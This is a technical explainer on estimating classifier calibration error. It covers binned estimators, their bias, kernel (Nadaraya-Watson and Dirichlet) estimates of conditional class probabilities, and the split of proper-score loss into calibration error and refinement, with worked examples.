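# Kernel estimators of conditional class probabilities for measuring classifier miscalibration

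## What a calibration error is and why it is hard to measure

A probabilistic classifier gives each input a probability for every class. It is calibrated if, among inputs given the same probabilities, each class occurs as often as predicted. Suppose a weather model forecasts a 70% chance of dry weather, 20% of rain and 10% of snow on certain days. If the model is calibrated, about 70% of those days will be dry, 20% will have rain and 10% will have snow.

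Meteorologists made such checks long before machine learning. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts into ten bands. It rained on 8 of the 15 days in the band from 40 to 49%. The paper also explains why calibration matters for decisions. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, the best rule is to act only when the predicted probability exceeds 0.8, but this holds only if the probabilities are calibrated. Neural networks are often miscalibrated, usually by being overconfident.

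A calibration error measures how far a classifier's predicted probabilities are from the actual class probabilities given those predictions. It is hard to estimate because nobody observes these conditional probabilities.

### The definition

Let $x$ be an input, $K$ the number of classes and $f(x)$ the prediction, a vector of $K$ non-negative numbers that sum to one. The set of all such vectors is the probability simplex. It has $K-1$ dimensions because the last entry of a vector is determined by the others. The simplex is a line segment for two classes, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. The label $y$ is a "one-hot" vector, with a 1 for the class that occurred and 0 elsewhere. A dry day has the label (1, 0, 0), which is one corner of the triangle. This encoding is convenient because the average of a set of labels is the vector of class frequencies in that set.

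The conditional class probabilities are

$$R = \mathbb{E}[\,y \mid f(x)\,],$$

the true class frequencies among all inputs that receive the same prediction. The $L_p$ calibration error is the average distance between $R$ and the prediction. In the form used by Popordanoska, Sayer and Blaschko (2022), in *A Consistent and Differentiable $L_p$ Canonical Calibration Error Estimator*, the paper that introduced the Dirichlet-kernel estimator of this quantity, it reads

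$$\mathrm{CE}_p(f) = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert R - f(x)\rVert_p^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad \lVert v\rVert_p^p = \sum_{k=1}^K |v_k|^p .$$

With $p=1$ this is the average of the summed absolute gaps, and with $p=2$ it is the root of the average squared distance. Other measures of distance, such as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, can replace the norm, but errors computed with different measures are not comparable. The $L_1$ error itself has two conventions. When the prediction is (0.7, 0.3) and $R$ is (0.6, 0.4), the vector formula gives 0.2, while papers on two-class problems usually count the gap once and report 0.1.

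Ten examples from Silva Filho and colleagues show how to calculate a calibration error. Four have the prediction (0.9, 0.1, 0), and their labels average to (0.75, 0.25, 0), so the $L_1$ gap between the prediction and the average is 0.3. The other six have the prediction (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and their labels average to (1/6, 1/2, 1/3), so the gap is about 0.87. Weighting the gaps by 4/10 and 6/10 gives an $L_1$ calibration error of 0.64.

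$R$ conditions on the prediction, not on the input. In the ten examples, the six with prediction (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) come from two kinds of input. The true class probabilities given the input are (0.5, 0.5, 0) for two of them and (0, 0.5, 0.5) for the other four. $R$ is the average over all six and matches neither kind. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives a medical example. A calibrated classifier assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to a group of patients, 60% of whom have cancer, but the group may consist of one subgroup in which everyone has cancer and another in which only 20% do. A calibration error of zero therefore does not mean that the probabilities are right for individuals, or even that they are informative. As *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) points out, a model that predicts the overall class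 frequencies for every input is perfectly calibrated.

Estimating $R$ is a smaller problem than estimating the class probabilities given the input, because $R$ is a function on the simplex only. Estimating the probabilities given the input would require solving the original classification problem perfectly, over images or patient records.

### Top-label, class-wise and canonical calibration

The definition above requires the whole vector to be correct, with $R = f(x)$ for every prediction the classifier makes. This is canonical calibration, also called joint, full, strong or multiclass calibration (Lane, 2025, *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*). Most published measurements assess a weaker form of calibration.

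Class-wise calibration applies to each class separately. Among inputs for which the classifier gives class $k$ probability 0.3, class $k$ must occur 30% of the time, whatever the other entries of the vector are. Top-label calibration concerns only the largest entry. Among inputs whose predicted class has probability 0.6, that class must be correct 60% of the time. Many papers call this "confidence calibration". Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, reserve "top-label" for a stricter condition that must hold separately for each predicted class, but the kernel literature uses the term in the looser sense.

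All these conditions are equivalent with two classes but can differ with three, as an example from Vaicenavicius and colleagues shows. Their classifier makes six different predictions, equally often. Each row below shows one prediction, using the classes of the weather model. The number before the arrow is the predicted probability, from $f(x)$, and the number after it is the true frequency, from $R$.

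| Dry | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 → 0.2 | 0.3 → 0.2 | 0.6 → 0.6 |
| 0.1 → 0.0 | 0.6 → 0.7 | 0.3 → 0.3 |
| 0.3 → 0.2 | 0.1 → 0.2 | 0.6 → 0.6 |
| 0.3 → 0.4 | 0.6 → 0.5 | 0.1 → 0.1 |
| 0.6 → 0.7 | 0.1 → 0.0 | 0.3 → 0.3 |
| 0.6 → 0.5 | 0.3 → 0.4 | 0.1 → 0.1 |

The largest probability is always 0.6. The predicted class is correct with frequencies 0.6, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.5, which average to 0.6, so the classifier is top-label calibrated. It also meets the stricter condition of Gupta and Ramdas. The classifier is class-wise calibrated too. For example, the forecast probability of rain is 0.3 in the first and last rows, where it rains with frequencies 0.2 and 0.4, or 0.3 on average. The other eight combinations of class and probability work out in the same way. But each row has two entries that are off by 0.1, so the canonical $L_1$ error is 0.2. For example, it is never dry on days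 with the forecast (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), which gives dry weather a probability of 0.1.

The errors cancel because the weaker tests pool rows that the canonical test keeps apart. In general, conditioning on less of the prediction can lower the measured gap but never raise it, so the top-label or class-wise $L_1$ error can be zero while the canonical error is well above zero. Neither of the two weaker notions implies the other. Silva Filho and colleagues construct a class-wise calibrated classifier whose predicted class is correct only 35% of the time when it is given probability 0.4. Vaicenavicius and colleagues give an example of a classifier that is top-label calibrated but not calibrated for any individual class.

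How much this matters depends on how the classifier is used. Vaicenavicius and colleagues imagine two image classifiers in a vehicle that both give "no creature" a probability of 0.9. One assigns the remaining 0.1 to "person" and the other assigns it to "animal". Top-label calibration treats the two outputs as identical, but a driver might well treat them differently.

### Why the data do not reveal R

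In the examples so far, many inputs shared a prediction, and we could compute $R$ by averaging their labels. Real classifiers output continuous probabilities, so two test images almost never receive exactly the same vector. Each prediction then comes with only one label, and the average is just that label.

Substituting that single label for $R$ gives a badly wrong estimate of the error. Suppose a two-class model is perfectly calibrated and predicts 0.7 for class 1. The label is 1 with probability 0.7, which gives a gap of 0.3 between prediction and label, and 0 with probability 0.3, which gives a gap of 0.7. The average gap is 0.42, even though the model's true error is zero. More data does not help, because each new example has a new prediction, so there is still only one label per prediction.

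Any estimate of $R$ therefore has to use labels from examples with similar predictions, which is valid only if $R$ changes slowly from one prediction to the next. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) states that, for continuous outputs, estimating $R$ is impossible without a smoothness assumption, which one cannot verify in practice. One must still choose which examples count as similar. A kernel estimate gives nearby examples more weight than distant ones, while the older and far more common method divides the predictions into bins and treats all examples in a bin alike.

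### The binned estimator

Divide the range of predictions into $M$ cells, or bins. In cell $m$, which holds $n_m$ of the $n$ examples, compute the average label $\bar y_m$ and the average prediction $\bar f_m$. The binned estimate of the $L_1$ error is

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\lVert \bar y_m - \bar f_m \rVert_1 .$$

For top-label calibration, $\bar f_m$ is the average probability of the predicted class and $\bar y_m$ is the share of correct predictions. This version is called the expected calibration error (ECE) and is most often computed with 15 bins of equal width. *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (2026) describes it as still the most widely used calibration metric.

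A small data set shows how much the bins matter. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, has nine images of cats, dogs and toads. The probabilities of the predicted class are 0.51, 0.58, 0.63, 0.64, 0.70, 0.78, 0.83, 0.85 and 0.92, and the predictions at 0.51, 0.63 and 0.92 are wrong. With five equal bins, the three occupied ones contain:

- 0.51 and 0.58, with average prediction 0.545 and accuracy 0.5;
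- 0.63, 0.64, 0.70 and 0.78, with average prediction 0.6875 and accuracy 0.75;
- 0.83, 0.85 and 0.92, with average prediction 0.867 and accuracy 0.667.

Weighting the gaps by 2/9, 4/9 and 3/9 gives 0.104. The same nine predictions under other divisions give quite different answers:

| Division of the interval from 0 to 1 | Binned estimate |
|---|---|
| One bin | 0.049 |
| Five equal bins | 0.104 |
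| Ten equal bins, with 0.70 in the lower bin | 0.176 |
| Ten equal bins, with 0.70 in the upper bin | 0.236 |
| One bin for each example | 0.409 |

The classifier is the same in every row. The third and fourth rows differ only in which side of a bin edge one prediction falls on. Such jumps in the estimate also make the binned estimator unsuitable for training by gradient descent, which is one reason Popordanoska and colleagues replaced it.

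The estimate increases down the table because splitting a bin can never lower it. Part of the increase is real error that was hidden in the larger bins, and part is noise.

Binning can hide real calibration error. If a model predicts 0.72 where the true frequency is 0.62, and 0.78 where it is 0.88, it is off by 0.1 in both places. But if a bin contains equal numbers of both predictions, the average prediction and the long-run average label are both 0.75, so the gap is zero. Kumar and colleagues show that in the two-class case, for any fixed set of bins, there is a distribution on which the binned error is zero while the true $L_2$ error is at least 0.49, on a scale that ends at 1. Vaicenavicius and colleagues prove that for any number of classes and any convex distance, the binned estimate with fixed bins converges to a value no higher than the true error as the amount of data grows. Kumar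 and colleagues also tested a recalibrated image classifier on 25,000 ImageNet pictures and found a top-label error near 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice as high with finer ones. The theory predicts this increase, although noise also raises the estimate when bins are finer.

The noise comes from bins with few examples. A distance cannot be negative, so chance deviations of the average label from $R$ add up across bins instead of cancelling. For the calibrated model that predicts 0.7, the expected gap was 0.42 with one example in the bin. It is 0.185 with four examples and still about 0.037 with a hundred. That is about three times the median true $L_1$ error (0.012, counting the gap once) in a benchmark that Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, built from 176 two-class classifiers on tabular data. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error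 Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated model whose outputs were distributed like those of a real image network, drew 200 examples at a time and used the standard 15 bins. Over a million repetitions, the estimated errors were systematically large. They found that the bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, which is a problem because a good recalibration method is supposed to produce such models.

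So the binned estimate can be too low or too high, and without knowing the true error one cannot tell which. Some choices are better than others. Roelofs and colleagues found less bias with bins that hold equal numbers of examples than with bins of equal width, and they found that the best number of bins grows with the sample. Theory gives the rate for a single probability. If $R - f(x)$ changes smoothly, the error of the estimate with $M$ equal-width bins is of order

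$$\frac{1}{M} + \sqrt{\frac{M}{n}},$$

where the first term comes from cancellation inside bins and the second from noise. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, derive this bound with a further term for unreliable labels, which drops out when the labels are correct. The two terms balance when $M$ is proportional to $n^{1/3}$, and the error then shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$. A thousand times as much data buys ten times the accuracy.

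One variant compares the average label in a cell with each prediction in the cell instead of with the average prediction. Popordanoska and colleagues compare their kernel estimator with this variant. Roelofs and colleagues show that it never gives a smaller value than the usual form. Unlike the usual form, it can overestimate the calibration error even with unlimited data, because it counts the spread of predictions within a wide cell as miscalibration.

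### Counting cells as classes are added

The discussion so far concerned one probability at a time, but canonical calibration needs cells on the simplex itself. Suppose that ten divisions per axis are enough. With three classes, the simplex is a triangle, and cutting each side into ten yields 100 small triangles. In general, shrinking a cell tenfold in $K-1$ dimensions divides its volume by $10^{K-1}$, so covering the simplex takes $10^{K-1}$ equal cells. A grid of boxes on $K-1$ of the probabilities needs fewer cells, because it can leave out boxes where those probabilities would sum to more than one. The number of boxes that meet the simplex is $\binom{K+8}{K-1}$.

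| Classes $K$ | Equal cells, $10^{K-1}$ | Boxes that meet the simplex | Average examples per equal cell, from 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 100 | 55 | 100 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 220 | 10 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 715 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,000,000,000 | 48,620 | 0.00001 |

With five classes, 10,000 examples average only one per equal cell, which is the hopeless case described earlier. Gupta and Ramdas therefore call canonical calibration infeasible to verify once there are four or five classes. Using boxes only delays the problem until there are more classes. With ten classes, there are still almost five times as many boxes as examples, and the boxes have become coarse, with opposite corners 0.3 apart even though each side is only 0.1 long. This shortage of examples per cell is the main reason so much of the literature uses top-label or class-wise calibration instead, where the cells divide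 an interval.

The averages in the last column also assume that predictions are spread evenly, but they are not. When Gupta and Ramdas ran a standard image network (ResNet-50) on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, nearly 92% of the top probabilities were 0.9 or higher. Such predictions lie near the corners of the simplex. The few cells there hold most of the data and are wide enough for gaps to cancel inside them. The remaining predictions are scattered over a huge number of cells, with hardly any neighbours. Narrower cells would reduce the cancellation in the corners but leave even fewer predictions per cell everywhere else.

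## Estimating class probabilities by averaging nearby labels

A binned estimator fixes its cells in advance, so a prediction near the edge of a cell is grouped with fairly distant predictions in the same cell but not with close ones across the edge. For each prediction $f$, a kernel estimator instead averages the labels of other examples, giving more weight to those whose predictions are close to $f$. The weighting function is the kernel, and the weighted average is the kernel estimate $\hat R(f)$.

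Suppose a two-class model gives class 1 a probability of 0.80 for some input, and four other examples have predictions close enough to matter:

| Neighbour's prediction | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel weight | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Label | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The weights add up to 10, and those of the neighbours with label 1 add up to 6, so $\hat R$ is 0.6 for class 1. The model predicted 0.80, which is 0.2 higher.

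Binning would give different estimates. One bin containing all four neighbours would weight them equally and estimate 0.75, for a gap of 0.05. If a bin edge fell at 0.80, the estimate would be 0.5 or 1, depending on which bin included the prediction.

A gap at one prediction is weak evidence of miscalibration. If the model were calibrated and each of these labels had a probability of about 0.8 of being 1, $\hat R$ would have a standard deviation of 0.23. The standard deviation would be slightly lower, 0.20, with four equally weighted labels, because the unequal weights make the average depend mostly on two labels. The estimate is useful only when one combines the gaps at many predictions.

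### Deriving the estimate from two densities

The weighted average follows from the definition of a conditional probability. Let $p(f)$ be the density of predictions at $f$, and let $p(f, c)$ be the part of that density that comes from inputs of class $c$. The frequency of class $c$ among inputs with prediction $f$ is then

$$R_c(f) = \frac{p(f, c)}{p(f)} .$$

If 2% of all inputs have predictions in a tiny region around $f$, and 1.2% of all inputs have predictions in that region and belong to class $c$, then the frequency of class $c$ in the region is 1.2/2 = 0.6.

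Neither density is known, but we can estimate both from $n$ labelled examples. A kernel density estimate replaces each observed prediction $f_i$ with a small hill centred on or near it and adds up the heights of the hills:

$$\hat p(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n k(f, f_i) .$$

Here $k(f, f_i)$ is the height at $f$ of the hill that belongs to example $i$, and the bandwidth $h$ sets how wide the hills are. For the joint density, we add up only the hills of examples in class $c$. Their labels have a 1 in position $c$ and all other labels have a 0 there, so multiplying by $y_{ic}$ selects them:

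$$\hat p(f, c) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n k(f, f_i)\, y_{ic} .$$

Dividing the second estimate by the first cancels the factor $1/n$. Doing this for every class at once gives the vector

$$\hat R(f) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^n k(f, f_i)\, y_i}{\sum_{i=1}^n k(f, f_i)} .$$

In the example with four neighbours, the estimated joint density for class 1 is $6/n$ and the estimated density of predictions is $10/n$, so $n$ cancels and the ratio is 0.6. Any other constant that multiplies all the weights also cancels.

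Statisticians call this formula the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, after Elizbar Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson, who proposed it independently in 1964. In 2008, Jochen Bröcker used kernel estimates to draw reliability curves for weather forecasts. These curves plot the estimated frequency of an event against its forecast probability, one probability at a time. Popordanoska and colleagues use the same formula for whole probability vectors, with a Dirichlet density as the kernel.

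For two classes, they also derive the formula from Bayes' theorem. They estimate the density of predictions within class 1, using only its $n_1$ examples, and multiply by the share of class 1 in the data, $n_1/n$. The density estimate contains the factor $1/n_1$, so $n_1$ cancels and the formula is the same. The method therefore doesn't need a separate estimate of how common each class is.

### Properties of the weighted average

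The kernel estimate is always a valid probability vector, so it needs no clipping or rescaling. Dividing each kernel value by their total gives non-negative weights that sum to one, and each label is a corner of the simplex, so the weighted average of the labels lies in the simplex. For example, if the kernel values for the neighbours of a weather forecast total 5 for dry days, 3 for rainy days and 2 for snowy days, then $\hat R$ is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

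The estimates are guaranteed to be valid probabilities only if the numerator and denominator use the same weights. With a different bandwidth in each, an entry of the ratio could exceed one. If each class is smoothed separately along its own predicted probability, the same example gets a different weight for each class, and the entries generally don't sum to one. The kernel must also be nonnegative, and at least one example must have positive weight so that the formula doesn't become zero divided by zero.

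Binning is a special case of kernel estimation in which the kernel equals 1 when two predictions fall in the same bin and 0 otherwise (Popordanoska, Gruber and colleagues, 2024, *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors*). The denominator of $\hat R$ is then the number of examples in the bin, the numerator is the sum of their labels, and the ratio is the average label. So bins and smooth kernels differ only in their weights. A smooth kernel avoids the jumps at bin edges, so one can differentiate the estimate and use it in training.

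How close $\hat R$ comes to $R$ depends on how smooth the underlying densities are. Popordanoska and colleagues prove that the estimate with a Dirichlet kernel converges to $R$ at each prediction inside the simplex if the density of predictions is Lipschitz continuous, meaning its steepness is bounded, and the bandwidth shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. The density of each class must also be smooth, because the numerator has to converge as well as the denominator. These conditions are a version of the smoothness assumption, which nobody can verify from the data. A network whose predictions cluster in the corners of the simplex may violate them there, because a Lipschitz density on the simplex is bounded.

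The formula is simple to program, but the weights can be too small for a computer to represent. Popordanoska, Gruber and colleagues typically use bandwidths between 0.01 and 0.0001. At 0.0001 the Dirichlet kernel raises probabilities to powers of up to 10,000, and $0.9^{10{,}000}$ is about $10^{-458}$, which standard floating-point arithmetic rounds to zero. In the preprint of their paper (2023), they therefore work with the logarithms of the weights and use a standard routine for adding numbers given as logarithms. For the numerator of class $c$, they run the routine over the examples of that class only.

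### From the estimate to a reported number

The calibration error is the average distance between $R$ and $f(x)$ over all inputs. A plug-in estimator replaces $R$ with $\hat R$, but one must still decide how to take the average.

Zhang, Kailkhura and Han (2020), in *Mix-n-Match*, a paper mainly about methods of recalibration, use the estimated density of predictions. Their estimator is the integral

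$$\int \lVert \hat R(z) - z\rVert_p^p \;\hat p(z)\, dz$$

over all possible predictions $z$. A computer approximates it by evaluating the integrand on a grid. For a single probability and $G$ grid points, this gives

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} \Big|\hat R\big(\tfrac{g}{G}\big) - \tfrac{g}{G}\Big|^p \;\hat p\big(\tfrac{g}{G}\big) .$$

In the usual settings, which Lane describes, the kernel is the "triweight". It gives a neighbour at a distance of $u$ bandwidths a weight proportional to $(1-u^2)^3$, and gives no weight to neighbours more than one bandwidth away. At half a bandwidth, a neighbour has 42% of the weight of an example at the same prediction. On synthetic data with a known calibration error, the estimator was always more accurate than bins, especially with small samples. Those tests come from the paper that proposed the method, and they favour kernels only for a single probability,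 the setting where bins work best.

The integral is defined for any number of classes, but the grid grows very quickly with that number. For a grid with steps of 0.01 and 10,000 examples, the table shows the number of grid points and the number of kernel weights needed to evaluate $\hat R$ at all of them.

| Classes | Grid points | Kernel weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 101 | 1 million |
| 3 | 5,151 | 52 million |
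| 4 | 176,851 | 1.8 billion |
| 5 | 4.6 million | 46 billion |
| 10 | 4.3 trillion | 43 quadrillion |

*Mix-n-Match* avoids the problem by measuring top-label or class-wise error, which requires only a one-dimensional grid. According to Popordanoska and colleagues, *Mix-n-Match* never implemented the canonical version.

The grid is unnecessary, because the integral is an average over the distribution of predictions, and the observed predictions are already a sample from that distribution. Popordanoska and colleagues therefore average over them:

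$$\widehat{\mathrm{CE}}_p^{\,p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n \lVert \hat R(f_j) - f_j\rVert_p^p .$$

Taking the $p$-th root gives the estimate of the $L_p$ error. Popordanoska, Gruber and colleagues compute $\hat R(f_j)$ without the label of example $j$. Each of the $n$ predictions needs a weight for every other example, so the number of weights is of order $n^2$, or about 100 million for 10,000 examples. The number of classes doesn't change this count, but each weight takes longer to compute when there are more classes. The average over predictions takes less computation than the grid when there are four or more classes, but more when there are two or three. For large test sets, they suggest evaluating on subsets.

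Averaging over the observed predictions makes the calculation feasible, but it does not increase the number of nearby labels. Both methods rely on the same $\hat R$, and Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025) object that the bias of $\hat R$ is hard to control in tasks like ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Their paper, *h-calibration*, proposes a recalibration method that does not use density estimation.

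With the 0/1 kernel, the average above becomes the variant of the binned estimator that counts the spread of predictions inside a wide bin as miscalibration. A smooth kernel with a wide bandwidth has the same fault, because $\hat R$ then averages labels over a broad neighbourhood, while $f_j$ is a single prediction.

### Absolute, squared and Kullback-Leibler error

The same $\hat R$ can be used with any measure of distance. The table shows three common distances between the prediction (0.8, 0.2) and the kernel estimate (0.6, 0.4) from the first example. Averaging the distance over all predictions gives an estimate of the calibration error.

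| Error | Distance at one prediction | Example | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ | $\sum_c \lvert\hat R_c - f_c\rvert$ | 0.4 | 0 to 2 |
| Squared | $\sum_c (\hat R_c - f_c)^2$ | 0.08 | 0 to 2 |
| Kullback-Leibler | $\sum_c \hat R_c \log(\hat R_c / f_c)$ | 0.105 | 0 to infinity |

The $L_1$ distance is 0.4 rather than 0.2 because the vector formula counts the gap once for each class. The Kullback-Leibler figure uses natural logarithms and depends on the order of the two vectors; swapping them would give 0.092. A class with $\hat R_c = 0$ adds nothing to the Kullback-Leibler sum. But the sum is infinite if the classifier gives probability zero to a class that occurs among the neighbours, so a single probability that the computer has rounded to zero can make the whole estimate infinite.

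Kullback-Leibler error increases much more sharply than squared error when a model is extremely overconfident. Suppose the true frequency of a class is 0.95 and the model predicts 0.99. Raising the prediction to 0.999 increases the squared distance from 0.0032 to 0.0048, a factor of 1.5, and the Kullback-Leibler distance from 0.041 to 0.148, a factor of 3.6. Popordanoska, Gruber and colleagues consider the Kullback-Leibler version better founded because it is defined only for probabilities, while squared distance treats the probability vectors as ordinary points in space. Whether the extra sensitivity is desirable depends on how harmful a confident mistake would be.

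Squared and Kullback-Leibler distance are both Bregman divergences, which have the form

$$D_F(R, f) = F(R) - F(f) - \langle \nabla F(f),\, R - f\rangle$$

for some strictly convex function $F$. The last term contains the gradient of $F$ at $f$. The divergence is the height of $F$ at $R$ above the plane that touches $F$ at $f$, so it is never negative and is zero only when $R = f$. Setting $F(p) = \sum_c p_c^2$ gives the squared distance, and $F(p) = \sum_c p_c \log p_c$ gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence. One program can therefore estimate a whole family of calibration errors, with $F$ as an input. The $L_1$ distance does not belong to this family.

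### Average loss, calibration error and refinement

Bregman divergences matter here because they connect the calibration error to losses that people already compute. A proper score is a loss that is smallest on average when the forecast equals the true probabilities. The two best-known examples are the Brier score, $\lVert f - y\rVert_2^2$, and log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the class that occurred. For any proper score,

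$$\text{average loss} = \text{calibration error} + \text{refinement}.$$

To see why this holds for the Brier score, consider all inputs with the same prediction $f$ and write $f - y$ as $(f - R) + (R - y)$. Squaring this gives two squares and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero, because the labels $y$ average to $R$, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert f - y\rVert_2^2 = \lVert f - R\rVert_2^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert R - y\rVert_2^2 = \lVert f - R\rVert_2^2 + \big(1 - \lVert R\rVert_2^2\big).$$

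The last step uses the fact that a one-hot label has length one. For log loss, the average at a given prediction is

$$-\sum_c R_c \log f_c = \sum_c R_c \log\frac{R_c}{f_c} - \sum_c R_c\log R_c ,$$

which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence plus the entropy of $R$. Averaging over all predictions gives the decomposition. Allan Murphy derived the squared calibration error from the Brier score in 1973, and Bröcker showed in 2009 that proper scores in general decompose in this way.

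Refinement is the average loss that remains after replacing every prediction $f$ with its $R$. It is low when the classifier separates inputs into groups in which one class dominates.

The ten examples from the previous section, with four predictions of (0.9, 0.1, 0) and six of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), illustrate the split if we treat them as the whole population:

| | Average loss | Calibration error | Refinement |
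|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.712 | 0.195 | 0.517 |
| Log loss | 1.118 | 0.286 | 0.832 |

The overall class frequencies are (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). Always predicting these frequencies would give a Brier score of 0.64, which is better than the classifier's 0.712. But perfect recalibration would lower the classifier's score to its refinement, 0.517, which is better than the constant forecast's score. The difference between 0.64 and 0.517 is the classifier's sharpness, which measures how much $R$ varies from one prediction to another. For log loss, sharpness is the mutual information between the prediction and the label.

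The decomposition also bounds the calibration error without an estimate of $R$. Refinement cannot be negative, so the calibration error is at most the average loss.

Recalibration can give a lower bound on the canonical calibration error. Temperature scaling, a common method, raises all the probabilities in a vector to the same power and rescales them to sum to one. This is reversible, so two inputs share a prediction afterwards exactly when they shared one before. Scaling therefore leaves each input's $R$ unchanged, so the refinement is unchanged too. Any fall in the average loss is an equal fall in the canonical calibration error, which must have been at least that large before scaling.

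In the 2023 preprint, temperature scaling of VGG16, an image network, on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 reduced its Brier score from 0.116 to 0.105 and its log loss from 0.338 to 0.246. Apart from sampling noise, the network's canonical Kullback-Leibler error before recalibration was therefore between 0.092 and 0.338, and its squared error was between 0.011 and 0.116. A kernel estimate is useful to the extent that it narrows these wide ranges, but an estimate well outside them must be wrong.

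### Two ways to compute the same error

Popordanoska, Gruber and colleagues use the decomposition to estimate squared and Kullback-Leibler calibration error in two ways. The direct estimate averages the divergence between $\hat R(f_j)$ and $f_j$. The indirect estimate takes the average loss, which needs no kernel, and subtracts an estimate of the refinement. The formulas for the refinement are

$$1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n \lVert\hat R(f_j)\rVert_2^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n\sum_{c=1}^K \hat R_c(f_j)\log\hat R_c(f_j)$$

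for the Brier score and log loss. Their summary of the estimators omits the constant 1 from the Brier version, which makes the refinement negative. Anyone who subtracts it from an average Brier score must put the 1 back. No indirect estimate is available for the $L_1$ error, because absolute error is not a proper score: if the true probability of rain is 0.7, a forecast of 1 has a lower average absolute error than a forecast of 0.7.

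The two estimates converge to the same value as the sample grows, but they can differ widely in a small sample. Suppose one example has a prediction of 0.6 for class 1 and label 0, and another has a prediction of 0.8 and label 1. For simplicity, suppose the kernel weights the two labels equally at both predictions, so that $\hat R$ is (0.5, 0.5) at both.

- Direct estimate: the squared distances are 0.02 and 0.18, which average to 0.10.
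- Indirect estimate: the Brier scores are 0.72 and 0.08, which average to 0.40. The estimated refinement is 0.50, so the result is −0.10.

A calibration error cannot be negative, but the subtraction can produce a negative estimate. If we swap the two labels, the direct estimate stays at 0.10, while the average Brier score rises to 0.80 and the indirect estimate becomes 0.30. Only the indirect estimate depends on which of the two predictions had the positive label, because it is computed from the loss.

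For squared error, the indirect estimate minus the direct one is exactly

$$\frac{2}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n \big\langle f_j,\; \hat R(f_j) - y_j\big\rangle .$$

With the true $R$ in place of $\hat R$, this difference would average to zero over repeated samples. It is zero when every neighbourhood consists of examples with identical predictions and includes the example's own label, because the labels in each group then average to $\hat R$. This is why both ways of filling in the table for the ten examples give the same numbers. With continuous predictions, neighbours have different predictions and the difference is rarely zero.

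Too much smoothing pushes the direct and indirect estimates of squared calibration error apart. Suppose a calibrated two-class model predicts 0.9 for half the inputs and 0.1 for the other half, and the bandwidth is so large that $\hat R$ is (0.5, 0.5) everywhere. The true error is zero, but the direct estimate is 0.32 because it includes the spread of the predictions. The indirect estimate is the average Brier score minus the estimated refinement, which is 0.18 − 0.50 = −0.32. For any calibrated classifier, smoothing over the whole data set gives two estimates of equal size and opposite sign.

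Popordanoska, Gruber and colleagues compared the two estimates on synthetic data. They drew probability vectors uniformly from the simplex, moved them somewhat towards the edges by temperature scaling, and drew a label from each vector, so the vectors were perfectly calibrated predictions. They then applied a stronger temperature scaling to make the predictions overconfident by a known amount. The direct estimate of the class-wise Kullback-Leibler error was closer to the true value than the indirect one. This result comes from a single synthetic design, but the direct estimate also has the advantage of never being negative.

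Computing both estimates adds almost no work because they use the same values of $\hat R$. A large disagreement between them suggests that $\hat R$ is poor, but agreement is much weaker evidence that $\hat R$ is good. For example, if the bandwidth is so small that each $\hat R(f_j)$ equals the example's own label, the estimated refinement is zero and both estimates equal the full average loss, even for a perfectly calibrated classifier.

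## Why Dirichlet kernels suit probability vectors

The weighted average $\hat R$ works with any non-negative kernel. The most familiar is the Gaussian, a bell curve whose height depends only on the distance between two points. It suits data that can lie anywhere, but predictions lie on the simplex, and confident networks put most of them near its edges and corners. A Dirichlet kernel is a density on the simplex, and its shape changes with the position of its peak.

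### How a Gaussian kernel fails near an edge

For a two-class model, a Gaussian kernel with a standard deviation of 0.05 lies almost entirely between 0 and 1 when it is centered on a prediction of 0.5. When it is centered on 0.99, 42% of it lies above 1, where there are no predictions. At a corner of the simplex, the share of the kernel that lies outside the simplex is one half with two classes, five sixths with three (the corner of the triangle takes up 60 of 360 degrees) and about 96% with four.

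A density estimate built from such kernels is too low near the edges. Much of this error cancels in $\hat R$, because the numerator and the denominator lose about the same share. But the neighbourhood is still one-sided, since a prediction of 0.99 can have neighbours at 0.90 but not at 1.08. Suppose the model is perfectly calibrated, its predictions are spread evenly and data are unlimited. Then $\hat R$ at 0.99 equals the weighted average of the neighbouring predictions, which is 0.956, and the model looks overconfident by 0.034.

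Statisticians call this boundary bias. With a Gaussian or any other kernel of fixed shape, the weighted average has a bias proportional to the kernel's width near an edge and to the width squared in the interior (Genest and Ouimet, 2024, *Local linear smoothing for regression surfaces on the simplex using Dirichlet kernels*). Halving the width cuts the bias to a quarter in the interior but only to a half near an edge.

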